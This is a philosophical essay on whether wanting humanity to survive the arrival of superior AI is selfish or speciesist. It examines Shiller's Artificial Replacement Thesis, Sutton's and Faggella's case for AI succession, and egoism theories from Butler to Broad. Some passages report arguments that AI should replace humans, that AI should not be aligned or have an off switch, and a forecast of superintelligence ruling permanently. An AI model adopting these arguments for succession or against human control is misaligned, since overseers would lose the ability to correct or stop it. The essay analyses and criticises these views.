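# Is It Egoistic to Want to Survive? Self-Interest, Species Loyalty and Arguments about Human Extinction

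## What the question is and the terms it needs

In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller wrote that there is "something selfish" about the fear that humanity may not outlast the arrival of artificial minds smarter than its own. This fear is a subject in the ethics of human extinction, which asks whether the end of humanity would be bad, whether it would be wrong to bring it about, and why. Most people come to those questions already wanting to stay alive and wanting humanity to continue. If those wishes are only self-interest, or a bias towards one's own kind, they may be poor support for a moral conclusion. Whether they are self-interested or biased depends a good deal on what those terms mean, and writers on the subject use them in different ways.

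Shiller moves between the two wishes. He closes his paper by saying that reluctance to accept replacement is understandable in "creatures attached to their own existence", and that such attachments lead to biases in favour of one's own sex, subculture, race or species. But a person can be attached to her own existence without being attached to the existence of human beings, and vice versa. A woman of ninety who has refused further treatment might leave her savings to a fund that tracks dangerous asteroids, because she wants humanity to continue but has no great wish to continue herself. Her neighbour might want every year that medicine can give him and not care what happens after his funeral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives a more everyday example of a parent who sets money aside so that his young children will prosper as adults, long after he is dead, although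 he will never learn whether the plan worked.

Someone who fears that machines will kill everybody usually has both wishes, since the disaster would frustrate both. So we cannot tell from the fear alone which wish motivates it.

### Self-interest and selfishness

A person's self-interest is whatever makes their life go better for them. Philosophers also call it welfare, well-being or prudential value, and they disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) lists three main theories. On desire accounts, people do well when they get what they want. On objective accounts, they do well when they have certain things, such as knowledge or virtue, that are valuable whether or not anyone wants them. Hybrid accounts combine the two.

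If desire theorists counted every desire, the woman of ninety would serve her self-interest by giving her money away, because she wants humanity to survive, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades would serve his. The term would no longer distinguish self-interest from self-sacrifice. Desire theorists therefore usually count only self-regarding desires. A desire for one's own pleasure is clearly self-regarding and a desire for another person's welfare is not, but philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. The desire for humanity to survive is hard to classify because the person who has it is also part of humanity.

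A desire can be neither self-interested nor aimed at somebody else's good. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, calls a desire egoistic if it concerns only what one takes to be one's own benefit, and altruistic if it concerns the benefit of at least one other person. He borrows from Bernard Williams the example of a madman whose desire is neither, because he wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral simply for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on altruism describes a student of literature who thinks *Ulysses* one of the supreme achievements of the human mind and wants each generation to produce readers who love and understand it. He is not trying to benefit those readers or himself. But his desire can't be satisfied without future readers, so he has a reason to want humanity, or at least someone who can appreciate Joyce, to survive.

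Unlike selfishness, self-interest is not in itself a fault. In ordinary speech, people use "selfish", "self-interested" and "egoistic" interchangeably, which makes Shiller's accusation seem easier to establish than it is. May gives the counterexample of someone who takes a nap she has earned. Her sleep harms nobody, so she acts for her own benefit without being selfish. Selfishness is giving one's own interests more weight than is permissible when the interests of others are at stake. A soldier who pushes someone else onto a grenade is selfish in this sense. *Psychological Selfishness*, published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, gives a similar account of how people apply the word. It holds that they perceive selfishness when they detect a desire to benefit the self that disregards others' desires and social expectations.

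The novelist Ayn Rand did not accept that "selfish" names a fault. She argued that popular usage wrongly ties pursuing one's own interests to disregarding other people. New Ideal, the journal of the institute that promotes her ideas, asks what to call a person who pursues his own interests while respecting the lives and rights of others. On the definitions just given, he is self-interested but not selfish, so the disagreement with Rand is largely about vocabulary.

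An accusation of selfishness is therefore incomplete until the accuser says whose interests the accused is neglecting and how much weight those interests deserve. For Shiller, they are the interests of artificial minds that could live better lives than humans on the same resources.

### Three theories called egoism

Philosophers use "egoism" for three different theories, one about how people are and two about how they ought to act.

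Psychological egoism is the theory that each person has only one ultimate aim, his or her own welfare. Psychological egoists accept that people want to help each other, but hold that they want this only as a means to some benefit for themselves, perhaps without noticing. May retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln, while arguing for this view, broke off to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the contradiction, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had gone on and left them. The theory is an empirical claim about everyone, so one person with one ultimate desire for someone else's good would refute it. Iris Murdoch makes a weaker claim when she says that human beings are "naturally selfish" (quoted in Moran 2025, *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*), because she allows a very small number of apparent exceptions.

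Ethical egoism is the theory that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises that person's self-interest. If I would benefit more from helping the local opera society refurbish its hall than from giving to famine relief, then according to ethical egoism I ought to help the opera society. Ethical egoists can approve of much kindness and cooperation, since other people tend to return it. But, as Kraut (1998) explains in *Egoism and altruism*, they cannot approve of helping others merely for the others' sake.

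Rational egoism has the same form without the word "morally". It is a theory about what a person has most reason to do, all things considered. Suppose a young man does not care at all about having a good pension, though he will care later, and his life as a whole would go best if he started paying in now. A rational egoist says that he ought to pay in despite his present indifference, because on this theory a benefit to oneself counts the same whenever it comes.

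If psychological egoism is true, everyone's attitude to extinction is self-interested, including that of people who look forward to being replaced. Calling the fearful "egoistic" would then neither distinguish them from anyone else nor show that their fear is a fault. An ethical egoist cannot consistently make Shiller's accusation, since on that theory a person who protects her own interests is doing what she morally ought to do. The accusation makes most sense coming from someone who rejects both theories and thinks that people can, and sometimes must, put their own interests second.

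### Partiality, the impartial view and speciesism

Partiality is giving extra weight to some people or beings because of one's relation to them. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Benjamin Lange uses the term to cover special concern for oneself as well as for family, friends and others with whom one has a special tie. A father who feeds his own children before a stranger's is partial, but he need not be self-interested, because he is after their welfare. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, called this kind of concern self-referential. Lange separates partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Perhaps you may give two units of happiness to an old friend when you could have given five to a stranger, though it would not be wrong to choose the stranger. Parents, however, seem to have a duty to look after their own children in particular. Lange's list of ties that might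 create such duties includes those to children, spouses, colleagues, compatriots and members of one's own species.

On the impartial view, equal interests count equally, whoever has them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from the point of view of the Universe, the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) illustrates how far some have taken this view with a case William Godwin described in 1793. A building is on fire and you can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books will improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother, and he asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my". His example also shows that counting people's interests equally does not mean treating the people alike. He chooses the archbishop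 because he also counts the interests of Fénelon's readers.

Most people find Godwin's verdict hard to accept. Partialists conclude that some partiality is admirable in its own right. Impartialists either deny that any partiality is admirable or try to justify the acceptable cases by impartial standards. For instance, a rule that parents care for their own children might serve all children best.

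Bernard Gert, whose analysis the same article sets out, held that impartiality is always in some respect and with regard to some group. An aid worker who ignores nationality and helps whoever is worst off is impartial with regard to human beings, but if she would save any human ahead of any conscious machine, she is not impartial with regard to conscious beings. Two people can therefore both claim to take the impartial view and still disagree about extinction, because they have different groups in mind.

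Speciesism is favouring the interests of one's own species because it is one's own. Critics use the word for a prejudice like racism or sexism, and Shiller's closing remark about bias amounts to this charge, though he does not use the term. By this definition, somebody who favours humans because she thinks only humans can reason, or love, or suffer in certain ways is not a speciesist, but she would have to extend the same favour to a machine that could do those things. Sidgwick thought that the individual's point of view and the point of view of the Universe were both non-arbitrary, but that everything in between, including the family, the country and the species, was arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on egoism questions this distinction. If being a separate individual matters, being a member of various groups may matter too, and if the impartial view is appealing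 because it draws no distinctions, then the individual's point of view is as suspect as the group's.

### Going extinct and being extinct

A person-affecting reason for or against an act is that it would be better or worse for some particular person. The reason not to break someone's leg is an example. Reasons about the distant future are often not person-affecting, because what people do now affects who will exist later. If one generation uses up its resources, its descendants will be poorer. But if that generation had conserved resources, different people would have met and had different children, so those poorer descendants would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, the waste is not worse for any of them. Shiller points out that most people still think the waste is wrong. Anyone who agrees needs a different kind of reason, such as that whoever lives in the future should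 live as well as possible.

Human extinction, in the ordinary sense, means that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Salon (2023) contrasts this with the special senses some futurists use. Extinction could happen in very different ways. An engineered disease might kill all eight billion people within a year. Or everybody might freely decide to have no children, and the last people might die in old age, comfortable and in company. Being extinct is the final state in both cases, when no humans are left on the planet. Going extinct is the process that leads there, including any deaths and suffering it involves.

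The process of extinction is reason enough to object to the epidemic. Billions of people die early and in fear, and there is a person-affecting reason against it for each of them. There are few such reasons against the childless world. The last generation might struggle with nobody younger to grow the food or nurse the sick, but the case stipulates that they manage well. Anyone who still thinks this ending is bad must therefore object to the state that follows, in which the happiness, music and discoveries that would have existed never do, though no particular person is there to miss them. Some philosophers hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad. Others also count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards, and a number of them think this loss is far worse than the deaths.

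AI succession, the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the leading form of intelligent life, could happen in either way. Machines that killed everyone would resemble the epidemic. Shiller rules out force and suicide and envisions replacement over generations, which is closer to the childless world, except that artificial minds would remain. An argument that this gradual replacement is acceptable does not automatically extend to the violent version.

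The accusation of egoism raises three separate questions. The first is whether it is egoistic, in any of these senses, to want oneself or humanity to survive. The second is whether such a wish can ground a moral objection to extinction. Answering the first does not settle the second. A murder victim's wish to live is self-interested, but hardly anyone thinks this weakens the case against murder. Nor does selflessness justify the devotion of a fanatic who would die for his race. The third question is how these answers affect the arguments for accepting extinction by machines, and in particular whether those arguments still hold if the people who resist them turn out not to be selfish.

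## The case that fear of being replaced by machines is selfish

The charge of selfishness is most convincing when it starts from a case without machines. Suppose a generation keeps burning coal because it is cheap, and leaves a much hotter planet to the people of the twenty-third century. Most people would call that generation selfish, even if a different energy policy would have led to different people being born, so that burning the coal made nobody worse off. If Shiller is right, people who insist on a human future are in much the same position, because they could leave the planet to minds whose lives would go far better than ours but would rather keep it for their own kind.

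### Shiller's two assumptions

Shiller makes two assumptions. The first is that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways we choose, including consciousness, emotion, creativity, friendship, religious and artistic insight, and free will in whatever sense humans have it. He does not try to prove this, but he briefly explains in a footnote why he finds it plausible. If neurons control what we do, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then the right arrangement of those parts would behave as we do. People already infer that other animals have experiences because their behaviour and inner workings are similar to ours, and he thinks we would feel considerable pressure to infer the same about such a machine.

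The second assumption is that it will be comparatively easy to leave human vices out of the machines we create. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we have joints that ache and minds that dull with age, we want things we cannot have, and we are often cruel to each other. An intelligent being need not have these flaws, so our creations could be caring, wise, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

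This assumption weakens the accusation of selfishness. The futurists Shiller accuses at the start of his paper are afraid because minds smarter than ours may be hard to predict and control. Anyone who could reliably leave cruelty out of a mind would have solved much of that problem. The futurists therefore doubt what he assumes, and they fear a different future from the one he recommends. His argument works better against someone who agrees that the machines would be kind and happy but still wants humans to keep the planet.

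### Harming the future and failing to improve it

The coal case illustrates what Shiller calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, that we should not improve our own well-being when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who those generations will be. His argument for replacement needs a positive counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle, that we ought to make later generations much better off if we can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice, again even if our choice affects who will exist. Many people who accept the first principle will hesitate over the second, because they think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Shiller argues that this distinction does not hold when the people concerned live in the distant future.

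One could defend the distinction by saying that the coal burners do something to their successors, while people who decline to build a utopia merely allow others to live less well. Shiller doubts that doing is worse than allowing. He thinks this idea is appealing because of a different one, that intending a bad result is worse than foreseeing it. But neither of his principles is about intentions, and the coal burners do not intend the heat.

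Another way is to say that we may not lower anyone's well-being but need not raise it. This distinction is clear between two living people. If I break your leg, I make your life worse than it was going to be. But if two policies lead to populations of different people, choosing between them makes nobody's life better or worse. A ban on lowering well-being can then only mean that we must not choose the worse-off population over the better-off one, which is the same as requiring us to choose the better-off one. A defender might reply that history was already on some course, and that we may not make the future worse than it would have been on that course but need not make it better. Shiller answers that it may be impossible to identify such a course when the future depends so heavily on what we choose.

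He also argues from policies with mixed results. A dam might give later generations electricity but flood a valley they would have farmed. If the harm counted against the dam and the benefit did not count in its favour, we could never justify building it, or adopting almost any other policy with large effects on the far future. So future benefits must have some weight, though not necessarily as much as harms. Somebody could still accept that benefits offset harms but deny that we have to go out of our way to produce them. The argument about identity is a stronger objection to that position, because it leaves no clear sense in which one population is harmed and the other only denied a benefit.

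### The Artificial Replacement Thesis

Shiller then compares artificial minds with children. Under the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, prospective parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. A couple choosing between two embryos, for example, should pass over the one with a gene for a painful disease. If parents should do this, Shiller sees no reason to consider only biological children, since he thinks it makes no moral difference that an artificial child is made of silicon and built in a workshop. He still prefers to rest his case on the Future Beneficence Principle, because Savulescu's principle concerns only the next generation, while the benefits of replacement would accumulate for as long as the artificial society lasted.

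He then adds the premise that the land, energy and effort that keep humans alive could instead support artificial minds with better lives. He concludes with the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which holds that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race so that the resources can go to them. He extends the argument beyond humans in a footnote, where he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose, which would also end the suffering of wild animals.

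Shiller has a gentler process in mind than the phrase "engineer the extinction" suggests. People might have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation might be much smaller than the one before. He says that the thesis does not justify forcing replacement on living people, and that it asks nobody to commit suicide. The Future Beneficence Principle requires this gentleness, because it applies only where the sacrifice to ourselves is comparatively small. The last humans would have to be able to live in relative comfort, and he thinks they could, with one another and their artificial offspring for company.

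He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species. He neither affirms nor denies that we have an obligation to do so, and he allows that we may do nothing wrong if we refuse, since a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say over what kind of children to have.

With these limits in place, humans probably would not die out. A few thousand people who kept having children could keep the species alive for as long as they chose, and nothing in the paper gives anyone the right to stop them.

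### Objections and places to resist

Shiller first considers the objection that imperfection makes our lives better, because triumphs mean little without obstacles and some chance of failure. He largely agrees, but replies that designers could give artificial minds obstacles too, including gambling problems and hopeless romances if those helped. He adds that humans would be very lucky to already have the best possible mixture of misery and limitation, and that we don't act as if we do. For example, we don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

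We could try to improve humans instead of replacing them, but Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, since our bodies were not made to be easy to fix and many of our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment. He adds that even perfected humans would need food and space, and that artificial minds that did not live on organic matter could do more with the same planet. The case for extinction therefore depends heavily on scarcity. If the machines could live just as well elsewhere in the solar system, humans could stay on Earth with little loss to the machines, and the case would be much weaker.

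The third objection is that humans, like giant pandas and blue whales, add to the diversity of the world. Shiller replies that designers could get more variety out of the same resources, and that humans have destroyed a great deal of natural variety. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of diversity. If the human species does have value of this kind, he says, we could keep a token number of people in small communities, which he thinks fits the spirit of his proposal. But a species with a few living communities is not extinct, so a person who values the existence of humanity for its own sake could accept most of what Shiller says and still oppose extinction.

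He recognises that readers may find the thesis so hard to believe that they reject one of the argument's assumptions instead, and he names three points at which they might object. One is to deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know that we had. He finds this reasonable, especially the second version, but warns that it does not answer the moral question and that later discoveries may undermine it. The doubt is more serious than he suggests, because if we could not tell whether our replacements were conscious, stepping aside would risk leaving a planet on which nobody enjoyed anything.

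They might also say that humans have an irreplaceable value. Shiller finds it hard to see what this value could be, other than that we are products of undirected natural forces, and he thinks it ad hoc to make naturalness a chief virtue. Or they might say that we owe future generations very little, which he calls an extreme view that few people hold.

He returns to people's motives only after he believes he has answered the arguments for keeping humans around. He also cites the philosopher James Lenman for the claim that it is not inherently bad for humanity to end sooner rather than later. Since he sees no good reason left for reluctance, he attributes it to attachment and bias. That explanation depends on his replies to the earlier arguments. If one of those arguments succeeds, people who resist replacement may have noticed something he missed.

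### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (in which machines learn from rewards through trial and error), also thinks that people should welcome AI succession. He begins, though, by predicting that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. No government or organisation can settle for all of humanity how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They will then go past the human level to superintelligence. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

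These four steps don't show that succession would be good, and Sutton grants that they allow for both good and bad outcomes. Everybody's death is inevitable too, but that is no reason to welcome it early or to stop caring how it comes. Sutton needs a further premise to get from his prediction to any advice about how to feel.

He also appeals to kinship. We can regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve, or regard them as strangers and be horrified, and to him this feels like a choice. In interviews for a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, summarised in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he asked whether any parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Patel objected that kinship settles little, because Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would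 be Nazis. Parents who hand over the farm to their daughter also usually expect to go on living in the house, so the comparison with children assumes that AIs would let us go on living alongside them.

The other addition is closer to Shiller's accusation. Sutton warned Patel against a "feeling of entitlement", the thought that because we were here first, things should always go well for us. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants, and suggested that people averse to change tend to think well of the present, which he considers pretty bad. Patel answered that someone unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was being proposed. That seems right, because people can ask that succession go well for humans without believing that humans are entitled to rule forever.

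Sutton has given much the same advice for several years. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that at a 2023 conference in Toronto, he proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI and argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he calls for people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", words he repeated in a 2025 keynote in Edmonton. In that keynote, he also described calls to pause AI or align it with people's goals as attempts at centralised control, driven by fear, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*.

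Sutton says much less about how humans would end, or whether they would. In Toronto he pictured AIs as something like fellow citizens who live in peace with people whose goals they do not share. He told Patel that any change should be voluntary. But if nobody can arrange how the world is run, as he claims in his first step, then nobody can make sure that the change is voluntary either. He told Price that there is nothing sacred about humanity, that most species go extinct, and that "it would be OK" if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He did not say how anyone would find out whether we were.

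### Larry Page's accusation

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made the best-known accusation of speciesism in this debate against his friend Elon Musk. They were arguing at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. The most reliable account is *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation whose sources included two of the guests. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and finally called Musk a "specieist".

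Musk's account is starker. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Page had called him a speciesist "for caring about humans more than AI" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* gives a fuller version, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page said that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk had a stake in telling it this way, since he presented the exchange to the jury as the reason OpenAI exists. The accounts disagree about the year, with Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, placing the argument at a party in 2013, but they agree that Page made the accusation. Only Musk's word supports the claim that Page would have accepted extermination. In the version based on guests' accounts,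 Page leaves open what would happen to the kinds of intelligence that lost the competition.

Fox Business took the headline *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* from Musk's retort in Isaacson's book. Musk was expressing affection for humanity and didn't mention his own survival, so "speciesist" fits the retort better than "selfish". His view may have changed since. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us, although he didn't say in the post what would happen to the bootloader afterwards.

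### Who defends succession now

Price called people who take extinction by AI calmly the "cheerful apocalyptics". Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told him that only a small number of people believe humans should get out of the way, but that they hold very influential positions. According to Landymore, Lanier said they regard other people's preference for humans as a "mind virus". If he is right, they are accusing those people of bias, as Shiller does, but in ruder terms.

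Some of them met at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, at an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Sigal Samuel, who attended, describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The organiser, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and experience bliss that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Like Shiller, he appeals to the better lives that others could have, but he adds that machines could spread such lives across the universe.

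People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Their attendance is weak evidence of what those companies' staff believe, because one speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, had come to argue that AI should remain a tool. Over drinks, though, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Samuel that it would be okay if no humans survived, since AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a large library would preserve the human spirit in much the same sense. A biologist at the same table wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. Vox also counts Guillaume Verdon among the successionists. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, and has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life.

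The difference between the biologist's hope and the researcher's matters to the charge of selfishness. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who reject succession by separate machines but want posthumans to take over from our biological species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. A man who hopes to upload his mind to a computer and live for a million years is the opposite of the woman of ninety who leaves her savings to the asteroid fund. Because he wants to continue himself and is willing to see the species end, he is in a poor position to call anyone else selfish.

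Many people who build AI hold none of these views. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes a May 2026 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that his company wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who told Teslo that he expects a superintelligence to rule us all permanently. Although he did not prefer this outcome, he was resigned to it and thought it much better than what he feared most, which was that everybody might die.

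### The charge as an argument

The accusation that runs through these writings and conversations can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Opposition to replacement rests on attachment to our own survival.
2. That attachment is selfish or a bias.
3. Such an attachment cannot outweigh a much better future for others.

Therefore, replacement is acceptable.

Shiller comes closest to holding all three premises. He explains reluctance by attachment, makes both of the accusations in the second premise, and derives something like the third from the Future Beneficence Principle, provided that we would lose comparatively little. Page's accusation supports only the part of the second premise about bias. Sutton's remark about entitlement also supports the second premise, but he attributes opposition at least as much to people's satisfaction with the present as to a wish to survive. He accepts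 the third premise if humans are holding the universe back. Faggella's torch argument supports the third premise and doesn't depend on the other two.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise means that opposition rests solely on this attachment. Somebody who opposes replacement because the machines might not be conscious, or because the transition might be violent, has a reason that the argument does not address. "Our own survival" also covers both the wish to go on living oneself and the wish for humanity to continue, which Shiller conflates. "Selfish" fits the first wish better, and "bias" fits the second. Anyone accused of bias may answer that loyalty to one's species is no more a prejudice than loyalty to one's friends.

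Shiller's main argument needs neither the first premise nor the second. He derives the Artificial Replacement Thesis from two assumptions, the Future Beneficence Principle and the scarcity of resources, without any claim about why people disagree. The argument would be just as strong if everyone who opposed replacement were wholly unselfish. If the Future Beneficence Principle is false, or does not apply to beings we would make in place of our own descendants, he cannot repair the argument by showing that his opponents are selfish.

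## Whether wanting to go on living is egoistic

Shiller's accusation is plausible partly because a wish to survive seems obviously self-centred. Someone who wants to live has a wish of her own, and that wish is about herself. These are separate facts, and one of the most common arguments for psychological egoism comes from confusing them.

### Whose desire it is and what it is for

Suppose someone helps a stranger across a busy road. Moran imagines an egoist who replies that the helper achieved her aim, so she got what she wanted, so she was out to gratify herself all along. The last step is false. The helper did get what she wanted, but what she wanted was for the stranger to reach the other side. Every desire belongs to somebody, whether it is for revenge, a well-run library or a stranger's safety, so we can't infer what a desire is for from the fact that it belongs to someone.

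The word "satisfaction" makes this mistake easy. Satisfying a desire means bringing about the thing desired, while satisfying a person means pleasing her. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom May quotes, distinguished "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" from "desiring one's own satisfaction". Either kind of satisfaction can occur without the other. A man who has sought fame may get it and find that it doesn't please him. A parent who saves for his children's adulthood may get what he wanted only after he has died and can no longer be pleased by it.

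The wish to survive is a harder case, because the person who has the desire is also the person it is about. A patient who asks for another round of chemotherapy wants her own life to continue. Her wish concerns herself because of what she wants, not because she is the one who wants it.

A desire can also benefit its owner without being about her in the relevant way. May describes John, who sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to put it out, not realising that he is looking into a mirror. John will benefit if he succeeds, but he isn't acting out of concern for himself, because he doesn't know that he is the man. Someone who wants humanity to survive may well benefit too if it does, since she is part of it. Unlike John, she knows this, so her motives may be mixed. But her desire is no more egoistic than his unless she wants humanity to survive because she will benefit.

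Moran goes further and argues that many apparently self-centred desires involve no thought about oneself. He borrows from the philosopher Kristina Musholt the example of a squirrel that sees walnuts on a nearby branch and jumps. To explain the jump, we need only suppose that the squirrel wants the nuts, not that it wants to relieve one particular squirrel's hunger in preference to all the others'. In another example, from Matthew Boyle, a man who wants to learn the clarinet usually just wants to play it. Wanting the world's clarinettists to include him would be a different and more self-involved wish.

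Some fear of death involves no thought about oneself. A woman running out of a burning building is trying to get away from the flames, and she isn't ranking her life above anybody else's. But a patient who weighs two more years of life against a drug's side effects is thinking about herself, and so is a man who lies awake wondering whether AI will kill him. Whether such people are egoists depends on what else they want.

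### Butler's argument that self-love needs other desires

The most famous argument against psychological egoism comes from Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). Butler distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular affections, which are desires for specific things such as food, honour, revenge or the good of a friend. People acting from self-love pursue external things only as a means to happiness, while people acting from a particular affection pursue the thing itself.

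He argues that happiness consists in getting things for which one has a particular affection. Nobody would enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone unless he already had an appetite for food and not for stones. So a person who had self-love and no other desires could not be happy, because he could enjoy nothing. Self-love therefore cannot be the only motive of anyone who is capable of happiness.

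Moran restates this as a dilemma for the egoist. If people want their own happiness but nothing in particular, their happiness can't consist in anything. If happiness is just getting whatever one wants, the claim that everyone pursues it is compatible with any desire, including a desire for a stranger's good. He offers the comparison of trying to help a friend who, when asked what she hopes for, says only that she wants her life to go as well as possible.

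Butler's argument refutes the view that a person could want happiness and nothing else. It also removes one reason to be especially suspicious of concern for others. On his account, love of one's neighbour is no further from self-love than ambition or even hatred is. People have ruined themselves for revenge as well as for friendship, without calculating their own advantage in either case. Butler's comparison also shows that a disinterested motive need not be a good one.

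But a careful egoist can accept most of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, I may have to want to play hockey for its own sake in order to benefit from playing it, but that desire may be as self-regarding as any other. If I enjoy helping people, I may want the power of being the one who helps for its own sake. Butler shows that we must desire things other than our own happiness, but he doesn't show that one of those things is somebody else's good. And not every pleasure depends on an earlier desire. The smell of bread from an open window can please someone who wasn't thinking about bread. May therefore suggests a more modest version of the argument, in which only some benefits presuppose a desire for the thing that produced them.

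Butler himself made an exception for the avoidance of pain, which self-love could pursue without any other desire. An egoist might use this exception to argue that people want to live because they dread the pain and terror of dying. But nearly everybody would mind dying painlessly in their sleep tonight, even if they did not know about it in advance, so this dread cannot be the whole explanation. The egoist can add that they would lose future pleasures, and many people do want to live partly for those.

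The better evidence against psychological egoism comes from people who give up their lives. Some soldiers who throw themselves on grenades may be escaping years of guilt, as an egoist may say, but there is no reason to think they all are, and a soldier who would feel guilty probably already cares about doing right for its own sake. An egoist might also say that we first learn to care about others because it benefits us, but a desire's origin does not determine what the desire is for. Even if natural selection gave people their fear of death, or their love of children, because those feelings helped their ancestors reproduce, people who have them need not be trying to reproduce.

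Psychological egoists can fall back on what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, the view that people act unselfishly only rarely, typically when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the act benefits friends, family or favourite causes. This view is much more plausible, but it is too weak to support the claim that everyone who wants humanity to survive is really thinking of themselves, because humanity could be one of those favourite causes.

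Butler also explains that people assume their own good must compete with the good of others because they think of happiness as if it were property. If I give you ten pounds, I have ten pounds less, but if you enjoy the sunlight, I can still enjoy it just as much. Wanting to survive and wanting humanity to survive are usually compatible in the same way. Helping to prevent a deadly pandemic, for example, serves both wishes.

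Butler did not oppose self-love. In a much-discussed passage, he allows that when we sit down "in a cool hour" we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not make us unhappy. He could concede this more easily than most of his modern readers can, because he thought virtue and happiness could never really conflict and trusted God to support the virtuous in the end. Without that assurance, his test seems to condemn the soldier, whom most people admire.

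### Broad's list of egoistic motives

C. D. Broad thought Butler had refuted psychological egoism so thoroughly that Butler sometimes seemed to be arguing against a view already defeated. In "Egoism as a Theory of Human Motives" (1950), Broad still lists the desires that one might reasonably call egoistic. The first is the desire for self-preservation, by which he means each person's special wish for his own bodily life to continue and special dread of his own death. He then adds the desires for one's own happiness, to be a certain kind of person, to respect oneself, to own things, to have power over others, and to have others notice, respect or love one.

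Broad counts the wish to go on living as an egoistic motive. But he thinks everyone has it, and having one egoistic motive does not make anyone an egoist. Psychological egoism is false of a woman who wants, for its own sake, a cure for a childhood disease she can no longer catch, however badly she also wants to live.

Broad lists self-preservation separately from happiness, and Sidgwick also distinguishes them. In his *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick accepts "egoistic" as a proper label for Thomas Hobbes's moral theory, but he notes that Hobbes's first precepts rest on self-preservation, while egoism as Sidgwick defines it aims at the individual's greatest pleasure. These aims can conflict, since a man in severe pain that nobody can relieve may still want to go on living. His motive is egoistic in Broad's terms, but an egoist of Sidgwick's kind would advise him against acting on it.

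Broad then turns to desires that are directed at other people but depend on their relation to oneself. A mother wants her children to do well for their own sake, but she would want it less if they were not hers. Broad calls relations such as kinship, friendship, ownership and membership of the same institution "egoistic motive-stimulants". They arouse or strengthen a person's concern without being its object. In *Self and others*, Broad (1971) describes common-sense morality as typically a form of "self-referential altruism". On this view, we should care about other people for their own sake, but we have stronger duties to those who are connected with us.

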